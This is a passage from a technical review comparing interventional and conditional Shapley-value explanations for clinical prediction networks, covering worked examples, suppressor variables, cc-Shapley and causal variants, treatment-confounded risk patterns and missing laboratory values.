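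Their experiments are less persuasive than the argument. Using simulated data and smartphone motion data, they computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear models and measured how far each value was from the input's weight times its deviation from the average. The interventional values were closer, but this was more or less guaranteed, because for a linear model that product is the interventional Shapley value.

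Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional definition fundamentally flawed. With two inputs, its attributions are the average of those under two causal assumptions. If the current pressure determined the earlier one, the credit would be 0.5 and 0. If the earlier pressure determined the current one, it would be −0.85 and 1.35. The averages are −0.175 and 0.675. The first assumption is impossible for a time series, since a pressure cannot affect an earlier one. This is a good objection to treating conditional attributions as causes, but their defenders mostly treat them as information.

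### The case for the conditional definition

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that the value function should come as close as possible to the model's output for someone who knows only some of the inputs. The conditional expectation is the closest in expected squared error. Someone who knows that a patient's pressure was 95 an hour ago and still guesses 80 for the current reading is ignoring relevant information. On this view, the interventional calculation is a poor approximation because it falsely assumes that the inputs are independent, and they warn that it can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

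Aas and colleagues therefore changed KernelSHAP to draw absent inputs from estimated conditional distributions. They report more accurate approximations to the "true" Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional ones. Each side has measured accuracy against its own definition, so such experiments cannot show which definition is better.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show that if a model's predictions were the true probabilities, the conditional score for a group of inputs would be the true probability of the outcome given those inputs. The attributions would then describe how informative each measurement is about the outcome. They tested this on survey data with ten yes-or-no inputs about drug use, using a random forest to predict whether a person had used an eleventh drug. They also trained a separate forest for each of the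 1,024 groups of inputs. The average gain in accuracy from adding an input agreed with the conditional importance values for the original forest.

In the two-pressure example, the earlier pressure's attribution of +0.675 shows that it predicts the network's output. Whether it also predicts the patient's outcome depends on how closely the output tracks that outcome.

### Impossible patients

Frye and colleagues also argue that the interventional calculation feeds the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose a patient in shock has a blood pressure of 80/45, and other patients' diastolic pressures average 65 with a standard deviation of 15. If the calculation keeps the systolic pressure of 80 and draws the diastolic pressure from those other patients, about one draw in six will exceed 80. No real patient has a diastolic pressure above the systolic one, so training never constrained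 the network's output for such a row, but the calculation gives that output the same weight as any other. The problem is worst for patients with extreme values, whose predictions are often the ones doctors want explained.

An unrealistic pair of values can consist of two numbers that are each normal on their own. In the two-pressure example, with the earlier pressure fixed at 1.5, about 45% of the interventional draws for the current pressure fall outside the region that contains 99.9% of real pairs. Such pairs cause no problems for a linear model, but a neural network could output almost anything for them.

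Frye and colleagues tested interventional and conditional Shapley values on simulated data where the correct explanation was known. Each record had 20 inputs that normally agreed, all near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of records, the outliers, the first five inputs disagreed with the rest. An outlier detector identified these records perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five inputs. The interventional values failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds when they had the most. The conditional values failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixes values from different records, which created disagreement between inputs, so it compared real outliers with artificial ones. Explanations of a network that detects sudden changes in a vital sign could fail in the same way, because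 splicing together hours from two patients creates sudden changes.

### Networks that agree on every real patient

Networks that give the same outputs on every input that can occur can still get different interventional attributions, because hospital records don't constrain their outputs on impossible inputs. Suppose a unit measures lactate only at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 and forward-fills the gaps, so the cells for 13:00 and 14:00 always hold the same number. Suppose also that three networks use these two cells differently, and that a patient has a lactate of 4.5, compared with an average of 2.5.

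| Network's weight per mmol/L (13:00, 14:00) | Interventional attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0, 0.10 | 0, +0.20 | +0.10, +0.10 |
| B: 0.10, 0 | +0.20, 0 | +0.10, +0.10 |
| C: −0.10, 0.20 | −0.20, +0.40 | +0.10, +0.10 |

All three networks add 0.20 to this patient's score and agree on every other patient too, so no test on the unit's records can distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on factors such as the random starting weights and any penalty on large weights. A clinician who saw a blue cell at 13:00 in network C's explanation might mistakenly look for a reason in the patient.

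The conditional values are the same for all three networks because the conditional definition uses only their outputs on realistic inputs. This is an advantage for questions about patients, but it hides how the networks differ on other inputs. If the unit starts measuring lactate every hour, the three networks will give different scores, and only the interventional attributions show in advance that network C responds to a rise between the two cells.

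The two definitions can give different importances even when the inputs aren't exact copies. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty if its output depended on the entry for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The interventional importance of sex dropped to zero, but its conditional importance remained similar because the other inputs carry much of the same information.

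Taufiq and colleagues did something similar with their two-input model. They changed its output only outside the region containing 99.9% of the data, which left its test error at zero. The input that the model ignored within that region then ranked first by interventional Shapley value for more than half the data points. They also describe deliberate manipulation, in which a model uses only race for realistic inputs but switches to irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones, which obscures its use of race in the explanation. A network trained on hospital data is unlikely to have been manipulated this way, but nothing in ordinary training prevents milder versions of the problem from arising by accident.

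### The model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right definition depends on the question. The interventional definition suits questions about a particular model, and the conditional one suits questions about the world the data come from.

Their example for the model comes from credit. They trained a logistic regression on loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking led them to change some features that the model hardly used. As with Janzing and colleagues' tests, the result follows largely from the definitions: in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly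 its interventional value. The example still fairly illustrates what an applicant facing this model would need to know.

Their example of an explanation that is true to the data uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise, then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had left out in favor of a correlated one.

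Interventional values for an elastic net, a linear model whose penalty encourages correlated inputs to share weight, worked about as well as conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. The lactate example shows why the two approaches can give similar results. Among all the networks that add 0.10 per mmol/L, a penalty on squared weights favors the one with a weight of 0.05 on each cell, and its interventional attributions are +0.10 and +0.10, the same as the conditional ones.

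Chen and colleagues also used data on 25,535 participants in a US health survey. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. They then calculated conditional Shapley values for these four inputs and for body mass index, which still got credit although the model did not receive it. This would be a mistake in an account of how the model calculates its predictions, but it can be helpful in an audit, since a hospital may want to know whether a network that never receives a patient's race is effectively using it through other inputs.

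For most charts in clinical papers, the natural question is why this network gave this patient this score, which the interventional definition answers better. Chen and colleagues also consider it the better choice for most uses of explanations. But clinicians often go on to ask which measurements indicate that a patient is deteriorating. That question is about the data, and a single chart cannot answer both questions when the inputs are correlated.

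### Copies, rankings and the "catch-22"

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two definitions a "catch-22". They object that the interventional definition creates impossible inputs, which is unavoidable when one input is calculated from others. For example, a network might receive heart rate, systolic pressure and their ratio, the shock index. For a patient with a heart rate of 120 and a systolic pressure of 80, the ratio is 1.5, but the interventional calculation will pair those two values with other patients' ratios.

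Against the conditional definition, they object that the answer depends on how many copies of an input the analyst counts. In the earlier example of heart rate and lactate, heart rate added 0.10 when it came first and 0.30 when it came second, so it got 0.20 of the total of 0.50. Suppose the scores are conditional ones and the lactate result appears in two cells. Revealing either copy reveals the other, so the second to arrive adds nothing. Heart rate now comes before all the lactate information in only a third of the orders instead of half, and its attribution becomes

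$$\tfrac13\times0.10+\tfrac23\times0.30=0.233.$$

Each lactate cell gets 0.133. When one blood test fills six identical hourly cells, heart rate gets 0.271 and each lactate cell gets 0.038. A chart of single cells would then make heart rate look about seven times as important as any lactate cell, although the patient, the prediction and the information are the same. Choosing to explain the data, as Chen and colleagues suggest, doesn't remove this problem.

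The same dilution occurs in measures of an input's importance across a whole population. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman show that if $d$ inputs are perfect copies and the outcome depends on only one of them, that input's Shapley importance is $1/d$ of what it would be if the inputs were independent. An input with no role in the formula for the outcome can get a large share of the importance. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases.

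In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) argue that the input ranked first should be the one that best recovers the prediction on its own. Supporters of conditional Shapley values should accept this standard, but the values can violate it. In the two-pressure example, the current pressure alone gives the output exactly and the earlier pressure alone gives 1.35, an error of 0.85, yet the earlier pressure has the larger attribution. Kwon and Zou found such reversals in models that used both of two correlated inputs, and found more of them as the correlation rose. Their method learns how much weight to give small and large groups of inputs, but its attributions no longer add up to the prediction.

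### Estimating the conditional scores for a long sequence

The two-pressure example needed only one correlation. For a 48-hour grid of 960 cells, an analyst has to estimate 461,280 variances and covariances, often from about 20,000 patients, even if the cells are assumed to be jointly Gaussian. Real hospital data depart from this assumption, with skewed laboratory values, forward-filled copies and codes for missing tests. Without the assumption, the analyst has to estimate a separate conditional distribution for every possible group of known cells.

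Frye and colleagues propose two ways to learn these distributions. One trains a generative model to fill in absent inputs. The other trains a surrogate network to predict the original network's output from partial inputs, with a special value marking the absent ones. On the drug survey, the surrogate's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the best possible 0.0436, compared with 0.0634 for interventional filling. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative approach.

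Frye and colleagues' survey and census data had at most 13 inputs, though the surrogate also did well on images of handwritten digits. Taufiq and colleagues think a surrogate is harder to train than the original model because it has to handle every pattern of absent inputs. Any mistakes it makes become part of the explanation. Frye and colleagues also mark absent inputs with −1, which would be ambiguous in Na Pattalung and colleagues' mortality network, where −1 already means that nobody measured the variable.

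*DynSHAP* (2026) applies the conditional approach to patient trajectories in survival analysis. It fits the conditional distributions to the background data and replaces absent cells with the values those distributions predict. In its illustration, the filled-in time courses look more realistic than those spliced together from other patients. This is an improvement, but the conditional scores depend on the estimated probabilities, which may still be wrong.

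### Restricting the draws to plausible patients

Taufiq and colleagues' own method, ManifoldShap, is a compromise. It draws absent inputs as the interventional definition does, discards combinations outside a plausible region $Z$, and averages the model's output over the rest:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z].$$

The region $Z$ could be the smallest region containing 99.9% of patients, or the set of combinations that a classifier labels as realistic. The calculation never uses the network's output outside $Z$, so changing the network there does not affect the attributions.

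For the two-pressure patient, the result depends heavily on the size of the region $Z$. If $Z$ contains 99.9% of real pairs and the earlier pressure is 1.5, $Z$ allows only current pressures between −0.13 and 2.83, and the allowed draws average 0.71 instead of 0. Half of that 0.71 goes to the earlier pressure.

| Value function | Current pressure (used) | Earlier pressure (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
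| Interventional | +0.50 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, region with 99.9% of patients | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| ManifoldShap, region with 99% of patients | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| Conditional | −0.175 | +0.675 |

The used input's attribution stays positive here, but the ignored input still gets most of the credit. This patient is an unfavorable case. In Taufiq and colleagues' simulation, the ignored input ranked first for 4% of data points, and for about 10% after they altered the model outside the region, compared with more than half for the interventional values. They acknowledge that a smaller region makes the method more robust but less faithful to how the model uses its inputs.

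Long sequences are again difficult. When the calculation fills hundreds of cells without regard to the known ones, hardly any of the resulting grids will resemble a real patient's record, so few draws remain to average. Taufiq and colleagues report that their method is less accurate when plausible inputs occupy only a small part of the space, as they do in an hourly record of vital signs.

### Grouping the inputs or changing them

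A simpler remedy is to treat the two pressures as a single unit instead of dividing credit between them. The unit gets +0.5 under either definition, because the definitions agree on the score when both pressures are present and when both are absent. Aas and colleagues similarly suggest combining the Shapley values of dependent inputs, and −0.175 and +0.675 add up to 0.5. However, the chart then no longer shows which hour mattered. The definitions also stop agreeing if the group is correlated with inputs outside it. Blood pressure is related to heart rate and lactate, so grouping by variable reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

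Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent quantities, for which the two definitions give the same result. The two pressures have the same spread, so their average and their difference are independent. The patient's average is 1.0, the change over the hour is −1.0, and the model's output equals the average plus half the change. Both definitions therefore assign +1.0 to the average and −0.5 to the change. This is a much better explanation for a doctor, who can see from it that the pressure has been high and is falling.

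Another rewriting also gives independent inputs. It uses the earlier pressure and the part of the current pressure that the earlier one does not predict, and the attributions become +1.35 and −0.85. Both versions correctly describe the same output, so the analyst has to choose the quantities that doctors find meaningful. With dozens of variables that depend on each other in complicated ways, there may be no convenient set to choose. Grouping can hide a further difficulty, which arises when an input matters only because it helps to interpret another.

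### What common software computes

The usual tools for deep networks follow the interventional definition, though they are often said to follow the conditional one. These include KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP, whose standard versions ignore correlation, and DeepExplainer, the SHAP package's implementation of DeepSHAP. DeepExplainer replaces absent inputs with values from the background data, as described in *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026), a quantum physics paper that used it.

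Researchers who want conditional values usually have to deliberately choose a method that estimates them, such as shapr, the R package by Aas and colleagues, or a surrogate network. For tree models, an older SHAP option uses the paths through the trees to account for dependence between features, but Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the interventional values. So if a paper on an LSTM or a Transformer gives the conditional formula but reports using DeepExplainer or KernelSHAP with default settings, its charts show approximate interventional values.

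## A diabetes test in which the sign of an attribution misleads

Chen and colleagues recommend the conditional value function for questions about the data, but the signs of its Shapley values can mislead about disease even when the values are computed exactly. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, demonstrate this with a simulated blood test that can be solved by hand. Although the predictor is optimal, its Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

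### A glucose reading after breakfast

A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The simulation generates the reading as

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrates eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrates average 60 g with a standard deviation of 25 g. Whatever they ate, 15% of patients have diabetes.

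To find the probability of diabetes, let $r=G-85-0.4C$ be the part of the reading that breakfast does not explain. In patients without diabetes, $r$ is pure noise around 0. In patients with diabetes, it is noise around 40. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds of diabetes by a factor that measures how much better $r$ fits the second bell curve than the first:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid G,C)}{P(Y=0\mid G,C)}=\frac{0.15}{0.85}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^2-(r-40)^2}{200}\right).$$

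The 200 is twice the variance of the noise. The logarithm of the right-hand side is $-1.735+0.4r-8$, so the log-odds of diabetes are

$$0.4\,(G-0.4\,C-109.34).$$

Two patients each have a glucose of 125. One ate 20 g of carbohydrates, so $r=32$, which is 3.2 standard deviations from a typical reading without diabetes and 0.8 from a typical reading with it. The log-odds of diabetes are 3.07 and the probability is 0.96. The other patient ate 60 g, so $r=16$, which is closer to a typical reading without diabetes. The log-odds are −3.33 and the probability is 0.03.

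The Shapley values follow from four scores. The probability is 0.15 with nothing known, stays at 0.15 with carbohydrates alone, and falls to 0.07 with a glucose of 125 alone. Carbohydrates therefore correct the probability only when they are added after glucose. The table also includes a patient who had a very large breakfast.

| Glucose | Carbohydrates | Predicted probability | Attribution of glucose | Attribution of carbohydrates |
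|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 20 g | 0.96 | +0.36 | +0.44 |
| 125 | 60 g | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 140 | 100 g | 0.02 | +0.17 | −0.30 |

Martin and Haufe plotted the attributions of 10,000 simulated patients and found the same pattern, in which high carbohydrate values tend to get negative attributions. Someone who took this for a fact about diabetes would recommend eating more carbohydrates.

The slope reading is correct here, since changing the carbohydrate entry from 60 g to 100 g without changing glucose lowers the log-odds by 6.4. But if the patient really ate 40 g more, glucose would rise by 16 on average, which would add 6.4 to the log-odds and cancel the change. The sign is negative because the predictor uses the carbohydrate entry to correct the glucose reading.

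### Colliders and suppressor variables

Carbohydrates and diabetes are independent across the simulation, but they are strongly related among patients with a glucose of about 125. Either can raise glucose, so patients with that reading who ate few carbohydrates probably have diabetes, while those who ate a lot probably don't. Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others influence (carbohydrates → glucose ← diabetes). Holding a collider at an observed value can create an association between its causes or distort an existing one. This is called collider bias.

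Carbohydrates are a suppressor variable. They are unrelated to diabetes on their own, but they improve the prediction by removing noise from glucose. Without them, the best predictor would give both patients with a glucose of 125 the same probability of diabetes, 0.07. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a more clinical case, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can improve its predictions by correcting blood pressure for age, which makes age a suppressor.

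This can happen in many ways in hospital data. If a network predicts a condition the patient already has, such as sepsis, most vital signs and laboratory values are partly effects of that condition, but they also have other causes. A fast heart rate can come from sepsis, pain or a drug, so an input that records pain or the drug can act as a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are common in real data, but they don't estimate how common.

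### A high body mass index that appears protective

A real risk factor can also get an attribution with the wrong sign. Martin and Haufe's second simulation predicts diabetes from body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar, this time in patients who skipped breakfast. A higher BMI makes diabetes more likely, with a probability of 12% at a BMI of 25 and 27% at 35, but the Shapley values for a high BMI are mostly negative.

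This happens because BMI also raises both blood measurements directly. Going from a BMI of 25 to 35 adds 6 units to average blood sugar, while diabetes adds 10, with a noise standard deviation of only 1. Suppose a patient's average blood sugar is 17 in the simulation's units and the glucose result is not yet known. At a BMI of 25, the expected value is about 11 without diabetes and 21 with it, and the probability of diabetes is above 99%. At a BMI of 35, the expected value without diabetes is about 17, so the probability is practically zero. Once the blood results are known, BMI is mainly useful for correcting them for its direct effect, and this correction outweighs its positive association with diabetes.

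Martin and Haufe chose these numbers by hand, and the numbers make the direct effect of BMI on blood sugar very strong. The example proves that the sign of a true risk factor's attribution can flip, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hospital data. It also shows that their definition of a suppressor is broader than the usual one, because it includes any input connected to the outcome through a collider, even if that input is informative on its own.

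### Which value functions credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for how a range of explanation methods treat a suppressor. Their outcome $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One input, $x_1$, is the outcome plus noise, and the other, $x_2$, is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, so $x_2$ helps to estimate the noise in $x_1$. The best classifier is linear, with weights

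$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights to an overall length of 1. With $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, one of the settings in the paper, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The input that contains no information about the outcome has a slightly larger weight than the one that contains all of it.

Wilming and colleagues then calculated Shapley values with several value functions. For a case with $x_1=x_2=1$, the suppressor's share comes out as follows.

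| Value function | What the shares add up to | Suppressor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | The score for this case | −0.71 |
| Conditional | The score for this case | −0.32 |
| $R^2$, with a new model fitted for each group of inputs | Accuracy over all cases | +0.11 |
| Weight times correlation with the outcome, from the full model | An approximation to that accuracy | 0 |

$R^2$ is the proportion of the outcome's variance that a linear model explains. The ordinary $R^2$ calculation gives the +0.11. The paper's formula gives −0.11 because it keeps the weights at length 1, whereas adding an input cannot lower the $R^2$ of a refitted model. Both calculations give the suppressor a nonzero attribution. Only the last value function gives it zero, because it multiplies each weight by the input's correlation with the outcome, which is zero for the suppressor.

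The conditional share also depends on $x_1$, so the same suppressor value can get different attributions in two patients even though the classifier is linear. Switching between the interventional and conditional definitions changes the size of the problem but does not remove it. Switching to another popular method does not necessarily help either, because gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients also attribute importance to the suppressor.

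Wilming and colleagues analyze only a linear problem with two inputs. They point out that suppressors in real data are unlikely to be completely unrelated to the outcome, and that it's then unclear how much importance to give them.

### Whether the credit is an error

Haufe and colleagues consider it a mistake, for most purposes, to credit a suppressor. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which allows an input to count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that people rely on this property whenever they use attributions to check a model against medical knowledge, discover risk factors or choose treatments. A doctor who saw carbohydrates counted as evidence against diabetes might reject an excellent model. An intensive care team might try to change a measurement that has no bearing on the patient's survival.

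The opposing view is that the attribution describes the model correctly and is wrong only as a statement about disease. This follows from Janzing and colleagues' argument for the interventional definition, that an explanation of a program should describe what the program does. The predictor does use carbohydrates. If we enter 60 g instead of 20 g, its output drops from 0.96 to 0.03, and any explanation of that drop must include carbohydrates.

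Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to find the inputs a model actually uses, and that a developer needs this information when deciding which inputs to drop. But they doubt that "using" an input has a clear meaning. In one of their examples, $x_1$ equals the outcome minus the suppressor $x_2$, so a model that adds the two inputs recovers the outcome exactly. The suppressor has as much weight as $x_1$, yet the model's output is statistically independent of it. Similarly, a hiring model with a large weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input, and the weight alone does not distinguish the two.

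The model-based view better describes what a standard SHAP value measures, since the calculation uses a trained network's output and never the true outcome. But Haufe and colleagues are right about how people interpret the charts. The sepsis researchers who took agreement with medical knowledge as validation of their network assumed something close to the statistical association property. Their test would count against a good network if a useful suppressor had the "wrong" sign.

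In the breakfast example, both sides could accept a chart that shows only glucose adjusted for breakfast, $G-0.4C$, which is all the predictor depends on. The adjusted values for the patients in the first table are 117, 101 and 100, and only the first is above 109.34, the point at which diabetes becomes more likely than not. Making this chart requires knowing that breakfast raises glucose and by how much, which is rarely possible for hundreds of cells in a neural network.

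### Repairing the sign with cc-Shapley

One way to avoid crediting suppressors is to consider the inputs one at a time. The Pattern method measures the covariance between each input and the model's output, and Wilming and colleagues show that it gives their suppressor an attribution of exactly zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal, which first fits a simple linear model around the patient. It then regresses the inputs on the linear model's output, because regressing them on the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model. PatternLocal needs enough training examples similar to the patient.

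Considering inputs separately misses those that are informative only in combination. Suppose a complication occurs when a patient has exactly one of two independent conditions, each of which affects half of all patients. Knowing about either condition alone leaves the risk at 50%, but knowing about both shows whether the complication occurs. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two yes-or-no inputs, but their example fails as stated because each input is informative on its own.

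Their cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context Shapley", keep the combinations and change how the calculation treats the other inputs:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j)=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Bigl(E[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-E[Y\mid do(S)]\Bigr).$$

The weights are the usual ones, and $S$ again runs over the groups of inputs that exclude $j$. An intervention sets the inputs in $S$, as in an experiment, but the input under study, $X_j$, is still observed.

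For carbohydrates, the only context is glucose. If someone could set a patient's glucose to 125, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Learning what the patient ate would then provide no information about diabetes, so carbohydrates get a cc-Shapley value of zero. For glucose, the context is carbohydrates. Giving the patient a breakfast of known size makes the glucose reading easier to interpret, so glucose keeps the benefit of the correction. Martin and Haufe prove more generally that an input's cc-Shapley value is zero if the causal graph (the diagram of which variables influence which) implies that the input is unrelated to the outcome. In the BMI example, BMI's value is its plain association with diabetes, about +0.14 at a BMI of 35.

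They also tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems, each with eight inputs and an outcome. They examined how the regression coefficient of one input changes when the model also accounts for a second. When the second input acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually moved the first input's coefficient far from its value without context, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the simulated data, which was possible because the systems were linear and their noise was not Gaussian, conditions that hospital data may not meet.

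Martin and Haufe's test on real data used measurements of eight signaling proteins in cells, with a causal graph from earlier research. The task was to predict the level of a protein called PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA when considered alone. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. One would expect this if collider bias had distorted the ordinary values, but it doesn't prove that the cc-Shapley values are correct, because nobody knows the proteins' true importance. The data points being explained also came from a simulation fitted to the measurements, so any error in the graph would carry over into the results.

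### What cc-Shapley requires and gives up

The method needs a causal graph of how all the inputs and the outcome affect one another, with no hidden common causes. A doctor can draw one in seconds for a laboratory test and a breakfast. It is harder in intensive care, where low blood pressure leads to a higher drug dose, which raises the next pressure and affects the dose after that. A graph for the 960-cell grid used earlier would need a node for every cell and probably more nodes for the treatments. Martin and Haufe considered only static data.

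The method also requires a lot of computation. In its basic form, it fits two prediction models for every combination of an input and a context, and 20 inputs give more than ten million combinations. Martin and Haufe mention faster approximations but did not study them.

A less obvious drawback is that cc-Shapley explains the outcome rather than a particular network. Martin and Haufe chose this because they want to know which inputs matter in the process that generated the data. Two networks that use carbohydrates very differently would therefore get the same explanation. The values also need not add up to the prediction. For the patient with a glucose of 140 and 100 g of carbohydrates, the predicted probability is 0.02, below the average of 0.15, yet the cc-Shapley values sum to +0.17.

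### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Other researchers have added causal knowledge to Shapley values with different aims. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) explain a model's output in a way that accounts for how changing one feature in the real world can change others. They criticize the usual interventional values for ignoring these indirect effects. In their example, a model predicts bike rentals for two 13 °C days, one in fall and one in winter. If the model uses only temperature, the usual interventional values explain both days identically, although 13 °C is cool for fall and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values give the season credit for its effect through temperature and can separate direct from indirect effects.

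*Asymmetric Shapley values* drops the symmetry axiom instead. The method averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, and can work with partial causal knowledge. In a network that predicted income from census data, sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it came before inputs such as occupation and working hours that it helps predict.

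The table shows the results of the main methods for the patient with the very large breakfast. An additional method, do-Shapley, is based on how the true outcome would change if someone set the inputs.

| Method | Glucose of 140 | Carbohydrates of 100 g |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +0.26 | −0.39 |
| Conditional | +0.17 | −0.30 |
| Causal | +0.23 | −0.35 |
| Asymmetric, carbohydrates first | −0.13 | 0 |
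| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | +0.17 | 0 |

Causal Shapley values still give carbohydrates a negative attribution. When carbohydrates come before glucose in the ordering, their effect through glucose cancels the model's negative correction for carbohydrates, but when glucose comes first, only the correction remains. The negative attribution is reasonable if the aim is to explain the model's output, but Martin and Haufe count it as a failure because they want to explain diabetes. do-Shapley gives both inputs zero because neither causes diabetes in the simulation, which is causally correct but useless for understanding a diagnosis.

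The asymmetric values arguably suit this patient best. They add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and the negative value for glucose makes sense because 140 is a reassuring result after so much food. In other cases, though, they can undervalue a useful feature. Suppose an infection raises a signaling protein, which in turn causes fever, and a model uses both to detect infection. The protein must come first in the ordering, and fever then adds nothing, so it gets zero even though fever alone is a good sign of infection. Heskes and colleagues also object that the asymmetric values can change when a causal arrow with no actual effect is added to the graph.

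### When treatment makes a dangerous condition look protective

Looking at carbohydrates alone removes the misleading impression of breakfast, but treatment can still give an input the wrong sign. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A rule-learning system found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

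Patients with both asthma and pneumonia really did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. A hospital that relied on a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent them home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it. The team feared that a neural network might contain similar patterns, for example in pregnant women, that nobody had thought to look for.

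Some invented numbers show how the sign reverses. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die on an ordinary ward, and 20% of those with asthma would die there. Doctors send everyone with asthma to intensive care, where only 5% of them die. A perfectly accurate model that doesn't have the level of care as an input then predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. Asthma gets a negative attribution, although it doubles the risk of death under ordinary care.

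Collider bias does not cause the misleading sign in this example, so cc-Shapley does not correct it. Asthma is associated with survival in these data, and the method preserves that association. Adding the level of care as an input would help only partly, because with two inputs, half of asthma's cc-Shapley value still comes from its association with survival when the level of care is unknown.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found similar patterns in intensive care using the risk curves of additive models rather than Shapley values. In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death was highest at a creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels, even though higher creatinine means worse kidney function. Patients with sodium above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than patients at 145, near the top of the healthy range.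 The sodium pattern appeared in all three versions of the MIMIC database, which together span about three decades at one hospital.

A network trained on the same records would probably learn these curves too. A patient's creatinine of 8 could then get a negative attribution relative to a reference patient's creatinine of 4, and a doctor might see it marked in blue even though the patient's kidneys have almost stopped working. The lower score may be accurate if the patient is already on dialysis. Using the score as a reason to delay dialysis would be dangerous.

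These cases strengthen the argument for attributions that describe the model, because a hospital needs to know if a network lowers its score for asthma. But the chart would show asthma and carbohydrates in the same color, although the sign for asthma indicates a dangerous model and the sign for carbohydrates comes from a sound correction. Telling them apart requires information about the patients and their care. Lengerich and colleagues plotted how often doctors gave particular treatments at each level of a measurement. Continuous dialysis use rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL, and extra water and electrolytes became more common as sodium passed 150 mEq/L. Treatment is therefore a plausible explanation for the falling risk, though they caution that only prospective studies could establish this and that some irregularities in the curves may come from having few patients with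 extreme values.

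## Missing laboratory values in ISeeU and DeltaSHAP

A hospital record depends on which tests doctors order as well as which treatments they give. Because laboratory tests are infrequent, most laboratory cells in an hourly grid hold values filled in by software. A Shapley calculation then removes and restores cells to measure how they affect the model's prediction. "Missing" can therefore mean either that no test was done that hour or that the Shapley calculation removed the value, and an analyst who confuses the two can produce a very misleading chart.

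### Missing from the record or absent from the calculation

A laboratory value is missing from the record if nobody took the measurement. The Shapley method treats a value as absent from the calculation when it temporarily replaces that value with a reference value. It can do this to a real measurement, and it can treat a missing value as present if the gap was forward-filled with an earlier result.

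Attributions can be confusing when the same number marks a missing test and serves as the reference value. Suppose the software records −1 for a test that nobody ordered, and the network has learned to subtract 0.05 from the score for that value because doctors tend to skip the test for patients who look well. If the reference is also −1, the cell holds −1 whether the Shapley calculation includes or removes it, so its attribution is zero. The 0.05 reduction becomes part of the starting score, which charts seldom explain. If the reference were an average result that leaves the score unchanged, the cell's attribution would be −0.05.

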